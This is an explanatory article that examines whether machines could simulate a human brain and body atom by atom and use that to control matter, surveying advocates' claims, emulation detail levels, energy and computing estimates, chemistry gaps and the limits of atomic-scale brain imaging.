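# Simulating the human brain and body atom by atom: whole-brain emulation and the claim that simulation would let machines reprogram reality

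## What is claimed, and the levels at which a brain can be copied

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves essentially as the original did. Science fiction calls it uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the standard technical treatment. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls doing so within our lifetime "a monumental task".

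Some forecasts of advanced AI include a more extreme idea, in which machines simulate an entire human being, brain and body, atom by atom. The machines come to understand thought and life completely, and use that understanding to rewrite living matter, and eventually the physical world, at will. This is easily confused with whole-brain emulation, which aims to copy the brain at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. That level need not be atoms, and emulation involves no claim of power over anything outside the computer.

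For the atomic version to hold, five things have to be true:

1. Brains and bodies obey physical laws that a computer can calculate.
2. Someone, or some machine, can measure the state of a brain or body in enough detail to start the calculation.
3. A computer that somebody could actually build can run the calculation.
4. Running it yields an understanding of how thought and life work.
5. That understanding gives control over living matter and the physical world.

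Any of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, a brain might obey computable laws but be impossible to measure, or a calculation might run correctly without improving anyone's understanding.

### Who has claimed what

No well-known advocate appears to have asserted all five steps together, and the phrase "reprogram reality", which sums up the last step, has no clear author. The existing claims cover only some of the steps, and some are much more careful than the full argument they seem to support.

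The claim about physics is the oldest. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all these data at once. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, which he introduced to explain why people need probability. His evidence that nature is lawful came from astronomy, where Alexis Clairaut had calculated the 1759 return of Halley's comet from the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace held that a molecule of vapour moves just as lawfully, and seems different only because of our ignorance. But a comet is easier to predict, because an astronomer can follow it with a handful of numbers,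 none of them about its atoms. Laplace also gave his intelligence only the ability to predict events, not to change them.

The modern form of the same claim is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is such a process, a computer can in principle reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom start from this thesis but immediately add that, even if true, it would not make the computation feasible. *Superintelligence*, an Idle Words talk about Bostrom's later argument on machine intelligence, lists a similar premise called "No Quantum Shenanigans": the brain is ordinary matter, and if we knew enough and had the technology, we could copy its structure exactly and reproduce its behaviour in electronics. Doing so would require the ability both to measure the brain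 and to compute its behaviour.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes nearest to claiming the whole chain. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, Kurzweil (2024) expects that within this decade "biological simulators" will produce some of the safety and efficacy data on new drugs in hours, rather than the years clinical trials take. He writes of "our ability to reprogram our outdated biology". He expects medical nanorobots to come next, destroying pathogens and adjusting hormone and nutrient levels in the blood. Finally, people would extend their neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with faster models of it running in the cloud. The digital part would eventually become powerful enough to "fully understand, model, and simulate the biological portion", so that a person could back up their thinking.

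Kurzweil describes simulation, understanding and control, but not a simulation of every atom. His order also differs from the claim's, because he puts mastery over disease and ageing some years before the full simulation of a brain. On his own account, then, the mastery cannot come from that simulation.

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes a bolder claim about physics and a milder one about detail. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that "maybe in the limit most natural systems can be simulated or learned" by an ordinary, non-quantum computer. He reasons that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the shape of a mountain, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, so a neural network should have a pattern to learn. His main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for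 predicting the shapes of proteins. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, and now predicts a new one in seconds.

AlphaFold has learned to predict where a protein's atoms end up without tracking their movements along the way, which is nearly the opposite of an atom-by-atom simulation. Hassabis hopes to progress from single proteins and pairs of molecules to a chain of reactions, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism. For the cell, he wants a "realistic enough simulation" to run experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the lab, with lab work kept for checking the results. He calls this a dream he has had for over twenty years. It was still unrealized in November 2026, when *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*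 (Greenwood, 2026) covered the Arc Institute's annual competition to advance the science behind it.

Most claims about control don't involve atomic simulation. *Programmable Physiology* (Wang and Olf, 2026), written for the British research agency ARIA, calls for technologies to "read, model, and modulate" human biology, from molecular networks to whole-body physiology, in order to treat diseases in which several bodily systems go wrong together. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis is less restrained in *The Age of Programmable Biology* (2026), where he announces his own fund to invest in the field. He writes that AI can already model what a change to a genome will do before anyone touches a cell, and that people can now design living products on a computer and then make them.

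The computer scientist Hector Zenil may come closest to the wording "reprogram reality". In *Reprogramming Matter, Life, and Purpose*, Zenil (2017) argues that people have been reprogramming matter for at least sixty years and may "end up reshaping the universe itself". Most of what he means has already happened. People turn silicon into computers, and biologists switch on four genes in a skin cell to get something like an embryonic stem cell. His own mathematical results are about computer programs, almost all of which can imitate other programs when given the right starting input. Extending those results to matter in general takes a further argument, and Zenil concedes that biologists who reprogram a cell can hardly determine what it will become.

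The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes more far-reaching outcomes than any of them. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, he lists ten convictions, which the futurist Giulio Prisco first drafted. They include mind uploading, "spacetime engineering" and bringing back the dead by copying them into the future. The list doesn't explain how simulating atoms would lead to any of this, and Prisco explained that "will" in it expresses intention, not inevitability.

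### Cells, molecules and atoms

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and when these signals add up to enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down another fibre, the axon. Ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane, produce the spike by opening and closing to let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the spike releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Ion channels and the receptors that detect those chemicals are proteins, long chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Proteins carry out most of the functions of any cell.

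A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and far more synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron.

The number of atoms in a brain can be estimated from its weight. Eighteen grams of water hold 6.02 × 10²³ molecules of three atoms each, so one gram holds almost exactly 10²³ atoms. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and is mostly water. Treating it as all water gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms. Fat and protein make up most of the rest, but they barely change the total because their atoms weigh about as much on average as those in water. The same rule gives 7 × 10²⁷ atoms for a 70 kg body and about 10¹⁴ for a typical cell weighing a billionth of a gram.

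The brain has about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ atoms for every neuron, so a model that describes a neuron with a few dozen numbers leaves out almost all the physical detail. Whether that matters depends on what the model has to reproduce.

### Simulation and emulation

An emulator is a program that lets one computer run software written for another. It reproduces what the other machine's processor and memory do but leaves out the currents inside the chips, because only the operations on stored bits affect the result. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. An emulation reproduces a system's outputs by reproducing its inner causal workings at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation can reproduce them by any means.

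They also give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x, which changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that F is the same rule as the first system's rule, f.

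Taken strictly, this definition rules out brains, because two copies of a chaotic system that start almost alike soon diverge, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore loosen it. A living brain works despite being full of noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise is practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the real brain could have behaved. Such an emulation would act in character but could not forecast what the original person will do, whereas Laplace's intelligence could.

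Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely generate a plausible but false answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there is none. More training on the diary cannot give the model this ability, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. In these terms, the diary model is a simulation, while what is commonly called an "atom-by-atom simulation" would be an emulation at the level of atoms.

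### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible levels on a scale they adapted from one John Fiala proposed at an Oxford workshop in May 2007. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
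| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment of a cell |
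| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of molecules, or a mechanical model of all the molecules in the brain |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

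The atomic claim belongs at level 10, or at level 11 if quantum effects matter. It is appealing because models at finer levels require less understanding of the brain. Nobody has a full account of what a brain region computes, but the basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, so someone working at level 10 could in principle produce a working brain without knowing anything about memory or perception. They would, however, need enormous quantities of simple data (the type and position of each molecule). Computing needs also rise steeply with each finer level, and at level 11 they may be fundamentally out of reach.

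Simulating a brain at a higher level, without the detail below it, depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale events do not depend on the details of the small scale. An engineer can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following its atoms, and a programmer can ignore the electrons in a chip. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large-scale behavior requires simulating the small scale as well. In the brain, the separation might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or at the point where concentrations can replace individual molecules.

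However, electrically stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, which is some evidence that small disturbances do sometimes grow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no workable gap exists. They also grant that simulating every particle would plausibly work even if the mind depends on quantum effects, but they think so much detail is probably excessive, because thought and behaviour seem to depend on events at scales much larger than atoms.

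Researchers usually expect the sufficient level to lie between levels 4 and 6, from spiking neurons down to the chemistry inside their compartments. This estimate comes from an informal poll at the Oxford workshop. Two participants thought a higher level might do, and two thought an early emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala suspected that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain and that a full account would need level 6 or something deeper. For levels 4 to 6, the group wanted scans that resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At the density of water, a block that size contains about 125,000 atoms, so these scans would fall far short of an atomic description.

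The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists. Zanichelli and colleagues later found experts still divided over whether copying neurons will be enough or whether a faithful emulation must include individual molecules and their changing shapes. Zanichelli's group thinks only experiments can settle the question.

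### What counts as an emulation

How successful an emulation is differs from how detailed it is. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts as milestones towards a successful emulation. For them, the first real success would be a model that shows the right general kind of activity, such as slow-wave sleep. A better model would produce the full range of human behaviour and learning. Better still would be one that resembles a particular person's brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom, like Zanichelli and colleagues, set aside the question of whether an emulation would be conscious.

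Those standards concern what a model does. Zanichelli and colleagues add one for how it is built, the "minimal brain emulation". This is the least a model must have to count as an emulation. They draw its requirements from seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation.

| Scale | Pure simulation | Intermediate grade | Most detailed grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring | Random or invented | Statistical rules from biological studies or partial maps | A complete, verified connectome (a map of all neurons and their synapses) |
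| Coverage | A small circuit | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Subclasses of neuron | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | None | Synapses that change with the timing of spikes | Full, with connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Not specified | Point neurons, which have no shape and fire when their summed inputs pass a threshold | Neurons with several compartments |
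| Neuromodulation (chemicals that alter how circuits respond) | None | Several signalling systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time | None, or only "before" and "after" | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A model with invented wiring, identical neurons and fixed synapses is at the simulation end of these scales, however lifelike its output. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Researchers measure how faithful it is separately, by comparing its predictions with recordings from the living animal.

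None of the seven scales extends to atoms. The most detailed grade for time starts at microseconds, while the atoms in a molecule move on a scale of femtoseconds, a billion times shorter.

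## How much computing and energy an atom-by-atom simulation would take

Chemists and biologists already simulate molecules atom by atom, using a method from the 1950s called molecular dynamics. Welch, Laughton and colleagues report in *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) that it is the most common biological use of ARCHER2, a British supercomputer. Their test systems range from 21,000 to 3 million atoms, and simulations of this kind usually cover nanoseconds to microseconds. Because so many people run these programs, the amount of computing needed per atom is well known, and estimating the total for a cell, a brain or a body is mostly arithmetic.

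### How molecular dynamics works

A simulation starts from a list of atoms, with three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity. The program calculates the force on every atom using a force field, a set of approximate formulas whose constants chemists derive largely from quantum-mechanical calculations. It then uses Newton's second law, F = ma, to convert each force into an acceleration.

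In one widely used force field, OPLS, a bond between two atoms behaves like a spring. Boussinot (2024), in *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, gives its energy as

U(r) = k(r − r₀)²

where r is the distance between the atoms, r₀ is their resting distance and k is the stiffness of the bond. The angle between two neighbouring bonds has a formula of the same shape, and a sum of cosines covers the twisting of a chain of four atoms. Atoms with no bond between them attract each other weakly at a distance and repel each other very strongly up close:

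U(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here ε sets the strength of the attraction, and σ is the distance at which the energy is zero. Charged atoms also attract or repel each other by Coulomb's law. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the sum of these energies. Even hexane, with only 20 atoms, needs terms for 19 bonds, 36 angles and 45 twists.

Once it has the forces, the program moves every atom a short distance, recalculates the forces from the new positions, and repeats. Each time step has to be short enough to follow the fastest vibration. If it is too long, an atom on a stiff bond overshoots, gains energy, and overshoots further on the next step, until the simulated molecule flies apart. A bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds, and Boussinot puts the longest usable time step at a tenth of that, or one femtosecond. Most programs can use two-femtosecond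 steps because they hold the bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length, which removes the fastest vibrations. At that rate, simulating a nanosecond takes 500,000 steps and simulating a second takes 5 × 10¹⁴.

The computation needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In principle every atom acts on every other, so a cell of 10¹⁴ atoms has 5 × 10²⁷ pairs to calculate at each step. But the forces between uncharged atoms fade so quickly that programs can ignore pairs more than about a nanometre apart. At the density of water, a sphere of that radius holds roughly 400 atoms, however large the whole system is. The Coulomb force between charges fades too slowly to ignore, so programs spread the distant charges over a grid and calculate their combined effect.

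### One human cell for one day

White (2025), a chemical engineer who co-founded the research organisation FutureHouse, used these ingredients to estimate the cost of simulating a human cell for a day. He assumes 10¹⁴ atoms, a two-femtosecond step, and 5 × 10⁴ FLOP per atom per step, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation such as an addition. The calculation is short:

86,400 s ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ steps

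4.3 × 10¹⁹ steps × 10¹⁴ atoms × 5 × 10⁴ FLOP ≈ 2.2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

White's total of 2 × 10³⁸ is therefore right, given his assumptions. A rough estimate supports his figure for the operations per atom, which is the easiest assumption to doubt. An atom with 400 neighbours accounts for about 200 pairs, since two atoms share each pair. A pair takes a few dozen operations, so the short-range forces alone take around 10⁴ FLOP per atom, and the grid and bookkeeping add to that. The speed of real software is also consistent with White's figure. In the best case that Welch and colleagues list, one supercomputer node simulates five nanoseconds per day for a system of a million atoms. At White's figure, the node would be doing about 1.4 trillion FLOP per second, which is plausible for such a machine. Simulating a cell in real time would take 1.7 × 10²¹ such nodes.

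To estimate the energy, White assumes future hardware working at 1% of the Landauer limit, a physical limit on the efficiency of ordinary computers. He takes this to mean 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule and calculates that the simulation would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ watts for six months. His inputs actually give 2.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 4.3 × 10²¹ joules in total, but an error of that size hardly matters here.

White's comparisons need more correction. He describes the imagined hardware as nine orders of magnitude more efficient than today's, but *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. White's hardware would need to be about 36,000 times more efficient than that, or four and a half orders of magnitude. He also says it would draw about 20 times as much power as the world uses. The same paper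 gives the world's primary energy use in 2021 as 5 × 10²⁰ joules, an average of 1.6 × 10¹³ watts. White's 1.9 × 10¹⁴ watts is about 12 times that average, and the recalculated power is about 17 times it.

On H100s, White's simulation would use as much energy as the world consumes in 300,000 years. Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient the present kind of chip, known as CMOS, can become before the energy lost in its transistors and wires stops further progress. Their middle estimate is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, around 200 times the H100's efficiency but only about 1/170 of White's figure, so his simulation would probably need a different technology.

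Running time is a separate problem that more power doesn't solve. The atoms can be divided among extra chips, but the steps must still run in order because each one needs the positions from the one before. To finish 4.3 × 10¹⁹ steps in six months, a computer would have to complete one every 0.37 picoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a tenth of a millimetre. One clock cycle of a present-day chip takes over a thousand times as long. Even at one step per nanosecond, which would be extraordinary, simulating the day would take 1,400 years.

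### From a cell to a brain and a body

White stops at a cell, but the same method extends to larger things. A brain has about 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms, so one simulated second comes to

1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms × 5 × 10¹⁴ steps × 5 × 10⁴ FLOP ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP

Simulating one second of a brain atom by atom would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules on White's imagined hardware. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so this is about three minutes of its entire output. A whole body has 50 times as many atoms and would take two and a half hours of that output.

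This can be compared with the computing power of the world's AI chips, which researchers usually count in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines this unit by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. For an H100, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵, according to the performance rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

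The total has grown since then. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reports Epoch AI data from July 2026 on more than 60 very large sites. Their combined capacity is 12 million H100-equivalents, which she puts at roughly 27% of deployed AI computing, implying a world total of about 44 million. That total may be somewhat high because some of the sites were still under construction, but it is consistent with the 2.6-fold growth in a year that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Forty-four million H100s could perform about 9 × 10²² operations per second.

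| Simulation | Atoms | FLOP | Energy on White's hardware | Time on all the world's AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cell, one day | 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10³⁸ | 4.3 × 10²¹ J | 78 million years |
| Human brain, one second | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10²⁸ J | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ years |
| Human body, one second | 7 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ J | 6 × 10¹⁶ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, and simulating the brain would take about 90,000 times that long. These times are underestimates, because they assume that every chip runs at its peak speed and that 8-bit numbers are precise enough. Molecular dynamics mostly uses 32-bit numbers, for which a chip's peak speed is usually about a quarter of its 8-bit peak.

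Memory would limit a simulation of a brain but not of a cell. Storing six 32-bit numbers per atom takes 24 bytes, so a cell's state would take 2.4 petabytes. About 25,000 of the Nvidia chips that Welch and colleagues tested, each with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory, could hold it. A brain's state would take roughly 800 million times the combined memory of 44 million of those chips.

The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But energy would stop this growth long before there was enough capacity to simulate a brain atom by atom. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Enough H100s to simulate one second of brain activity in a year would draw about a fifth of the Sun's output.

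### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. As the science site FirstPrinciples explains, adding two numbers leaves only their sum, and nobody can tell from the sum which two numbers went in.

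One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, and how many FLOP that allows depends on the precision. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. White's figure implies about 60 erasures per FLOP, close to what the same method gives for 64-bit numbers. If his hardware reached the full Landauer limit instead of 1% of it, simulating a cell for a day would take about as much energy as the world uses in a month, and simulating a brain for one second would still take as much as the world uses in 1.4 million years.

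The usual reply is that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every operation backwards, so it never has to erase anything along the way and can in principle use less energy than the limit suggests. Molecular dynamics suits this approach unusually well because Newton's laws work both forwards and backwards in time, and so do the standard methods for moving the atoms, provided the program handles rounding carefully. At least one company, Vaire Computing, is working on reversible chips.

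In reversible circuits, the energy lost in each operation is roughly proportional to the circuit's speed, so saving energy means running slowly. Potapov (2026) similarly points out in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that Landauer's formula assumes infinitely slow operation. Running slowly is practical when a job splits into parts that can run side by side, but the steps of molecular dynamics have to run one after another.

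Suppose, generously, that a machine could take one step per nanosecond while working at the Landauer limit. To simulate one second of a brain with the energy the world uses in a year, it would have to become 1.4 million times more efficient, and so run 1.4 million times slower. Simulating that second would then take about 22,000 years. A better circuit might avoid this trade-off between efficiency and speed, but nobody has built one that comes anywhere near the Landauer limit.

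More fundamental limits apply to a computer's speed. In 1962, the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum relation between energy and frequency, and argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) uses a later theorem that a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state. By this limit, a kilogram of matter that used all its mass as energy could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second.

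Even if each FLOP took a thousand elementary operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could simulate one second of brain activity in under a hundredth of a second. The computer would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. So the laws of physics don't forbid an atomic simulation of a brain, but a machine that could run one quickly would be nothing like a computer anyone knows how to build.

### The missing chemistry

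Even with all this energy, White's method would not produce a living cell. A living cell constantly breaks and forms chemical bonds, for example when it digests sugar, copies DNA or builds a protein. In the spring formula, a bond's energy rises without limit as its atoms move apart, so the bond can never break. New bonds can't form either, because the program fixes the list of bonds at the start.

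A force field of this kind can simulate a sodium ion entering a neuron through an open channel, because no bond has to break. But it can't simulate the pump that pushes the ion back out, because the pump gets its energy by breaking a bond in a molecule called ATP. Without working pumps, neurons eventually lose the ability to fire.

Chemists have several ways to simulate reactions. Reactive force fields use more elaborate formulas that let bonds form and break. They typically take tens of times more computation than ordinary force fields, and are reliable only for the kinds of reaction their makers fitted them to. Another approach models the site of a reaction with quantum mechanics and everything else with an ordinary force field. This works well for a single enzyme, but reactions happen almost everywhere in a cell.

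The remaining option is to calculate the behaviour of the electrons throughout. The computation needed to solve the quantum equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists approximate. With the most popular method, density functional theory in its standard form, the computation grows with the cube of the system's size. With coupled cluster, a more accurate method, it grows with the seventh power, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 128.

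Going from 1,000 atoms to the 10¹⁴ in a cell multiplies the computation needed for an ordinary molecular dynamics step by 10¹¹. With standard density functional theory, the factor is 10³³. Some versions of the theory avoid this growth by ignoring distant electrons, much as force fields ignore distant pairs of atoms, but they still need far more computation per atom. Even if quantum chemistry needed only a thousand times as much computation per atom as a force field, simulating one day of a cell would take 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

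Force fields are also less settled than they look from their formulas. Welch and colleagues note that the five main molecular dynamics packages implement somewhat different physics and often give different results.

### Machine-learned force fields and quantum computers

Machine learning has made these calculations much more accurate. A machine-learned force field is a neural network that takes the positions of nearby atoms and predicts the forces that a quantum calculation would give. Training one requires many quantum calculations, but they only have to be done once. Levine and colleagues released a collection of more than 100 million such calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025). AI2BMD, a system that Wang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, simulates proteins of more than 10,000 atoms at close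 to quantum accuracy and runs several orders of magnitude faster than density functional theory.

These networks can also handle reactions, which the simple formulas miss, if their training data include them. The computation they need grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to its cube. But they are slower than the simple formulas, and they still need steps of about a femtosecond because the atoms vibrate just as fast. A network that used a million FLOP per atom would raise White's total twentyfold.

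Quantum computers could in principle go further, since they can represent electrons directly and avoid the exponential growth. The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of 18 atoms in the enzyme that lets bacteria take nitrogen from the air. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a quantum computer with about four million physical qubits could calculate its lowest energy in under four days. Later designs need fewer qubits, but IBM's Condor chip of 2023 had only 1,121. The calculation would also give just one energy for one arrangement of 18 atoms, while simulating White's cell requires calculating the forces on 10¹⁴ atoms 4.3 × 10¹⁹ times.

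A quantum computer would still face the energy problem. Its basic operations are nearly reversible, but *Bits per Joule*, a LessWrong post, argues that preparing the qubits, measuring them and correcting their errors brings back the energy losses Landauer described. The most likely use for these machines is to check difficult reactions and supply better training data for learned force fields.

### Cheaper ways to simulate

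These figures rule out simulating a brain or a body by brute force. No foreseeable improvement in chips would close the gap, and it widens further because the figures leave out some of the chemistry and the steps must be computed in order. The energy needed to simulate a single cell is less out of reach, but the simulation would still take far too long.

None of this applies to models that leave out atoms. The mildest form of coarse-graining merges a few neighbouring atoms into one heavier grain. Heavier grains vibrate more slowly, so the program can take longer time steps, and it also has fewer forces to calculate. According to Boussinot, these two effects together increase the simulated time by a factor of more than 100. Much can be left out, because most of the atoms in a typical simulation belong to water molecules. In the smallest system that Welch and colleagues tested, only 642 of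 the 21,000 atoms belong to the protein.

A hundredfold saving makes little difference when a simulation needs 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but a model that leaves out atoms altogether can save far more. The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) describes a model that simulated the whole 105-minute cell cycle of a very simple bacterium in six days, using one graphics chip for copying the DNA and another for everything else. The real bacterium is about 400 nanometres across, so it contains around 3 × 10⁹ atoms, and simulating all of them for 105 minutes would take about 5 × 10³² FLOP by White's method. Two H100s at full speed could perform about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in six days. The coarser model therefore used at least a hundred billion times less computing, although it reveals much less about what individual molecules are doing.

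Learned shortcuts save work by predicting the result without simulating each step. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape this way. BioEmu, a more recent program that Lewis and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, takes an hour on one chip to generate thousands of the shapes a protein moves between, but it doesn't give their order. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, so the shortcut still depended on brute-force simulation of small systems. Several groups now want to do something similar for whole cells. Eric Xing of the company GenBio AI described the aim to Axios as "building a simulator of biology" in *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026).

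These savings require some of the understanding that an atom-by-atom simulation could do without. A coarser model works only if its makers know which details they can safely leave out, and a learned model works only if its training data cover the situations that matter.

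## Whether the atoms could be measured and their behaviour predicted

An atom-by-atom simulation starts from the position and velocity of each atom. When chemists simulate a single protein, they usually take its structure from a public database, surround it with water molecules, and assign random velocities that suit the temperature. Simulating a particular person's brain would require measuring that brain. The two existing methods that come closest to locating atoms in biological material both need a tiny frozen sample, which they damage or destroy.

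### What microscopes can locate

In cryo-electron tomography, researchers freeze a sample so fast that its water sets like glass instead of forming ice crystals. They tilt it in an electron microscope, take a picture at each angle, and combine the pictures by computer into a three-dimensional image. The sample must be extremely thin, because electrons typically travel only 300 to 400 nanometres through it before they lose energy and blur the picture, according to *Optimized tissue sample preparation for cryo-electron tomography using serial lift-out* (2026).

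Researchers therefore use a beam of ions to carve out slices 150 to 300 nanometres thick. Corroyer-Dulmont, Masson and Quemin (2026) explain in *Towards Integrative and Multi-Scale Imaging with Recent Advances in Cryo-Electron Tomography* that the beam destroys most of the surrounding sample and can damage the slice itself to a depth of 60 nanometres. The electrons then do further damage with every picture. Microscopists limit this by using few electrons, which makes the images noisy.

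*A generalizable and targeted molecular biopsy approach for in situ cryogenic electron tomography of vitreous brain tissue* (2025) describes how the method can show molecules in finer than nanometre detail, but only by averaging many small volumes that contain the same kind of molecule. The average gives the typical shape of a protein but not the positions of the atoms in any one copy, which an atomic simulation of a particular brain would need.

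Atom probe tomography registers atoms one by one, or in small clusters. The operator shapes the sample into a needle and applies an electric field strong enough to pull charged atoms off its tip. A detector records where each atom lands and how long it took to arrive. The position shows where the atom came from, and the travel time helps identify the element. The method works well on metals. Zhang, Aota and colleagues (2025) tried it on a frozen solution of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, in *Atom probe tomography of hydrated biomacromolecules*. They recorded 69 million ions from one needle, but the protein had apparently broken apart because the solution froze too slowly and ice crystals formed. They also analysed pure water frozen under high pressure, which suggests that it may later be possible to analyse intact proteins.

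Many of those ions were clusters of water molecules. Even if each ion contained ten atoms, a brain would fill about 2 × 10¹⁷ such needles. At the detection rates Zhang and colleagues used, measuring each needle takes between 14 hours and two and a half days. Instruments of this kind also miss about a fifth of the ions.

Freezing is a problem too. Corroyer-Dulmont and colleagues put the limit for high-pressure freezing at a thickness of about a quarter of a millimetre. Thicker samples freeze badly without protective chemicals, which can distort the tissue. Researchers would have to cut a brain into thin sections before freezing it, which would alter the tissue they meant to measure.

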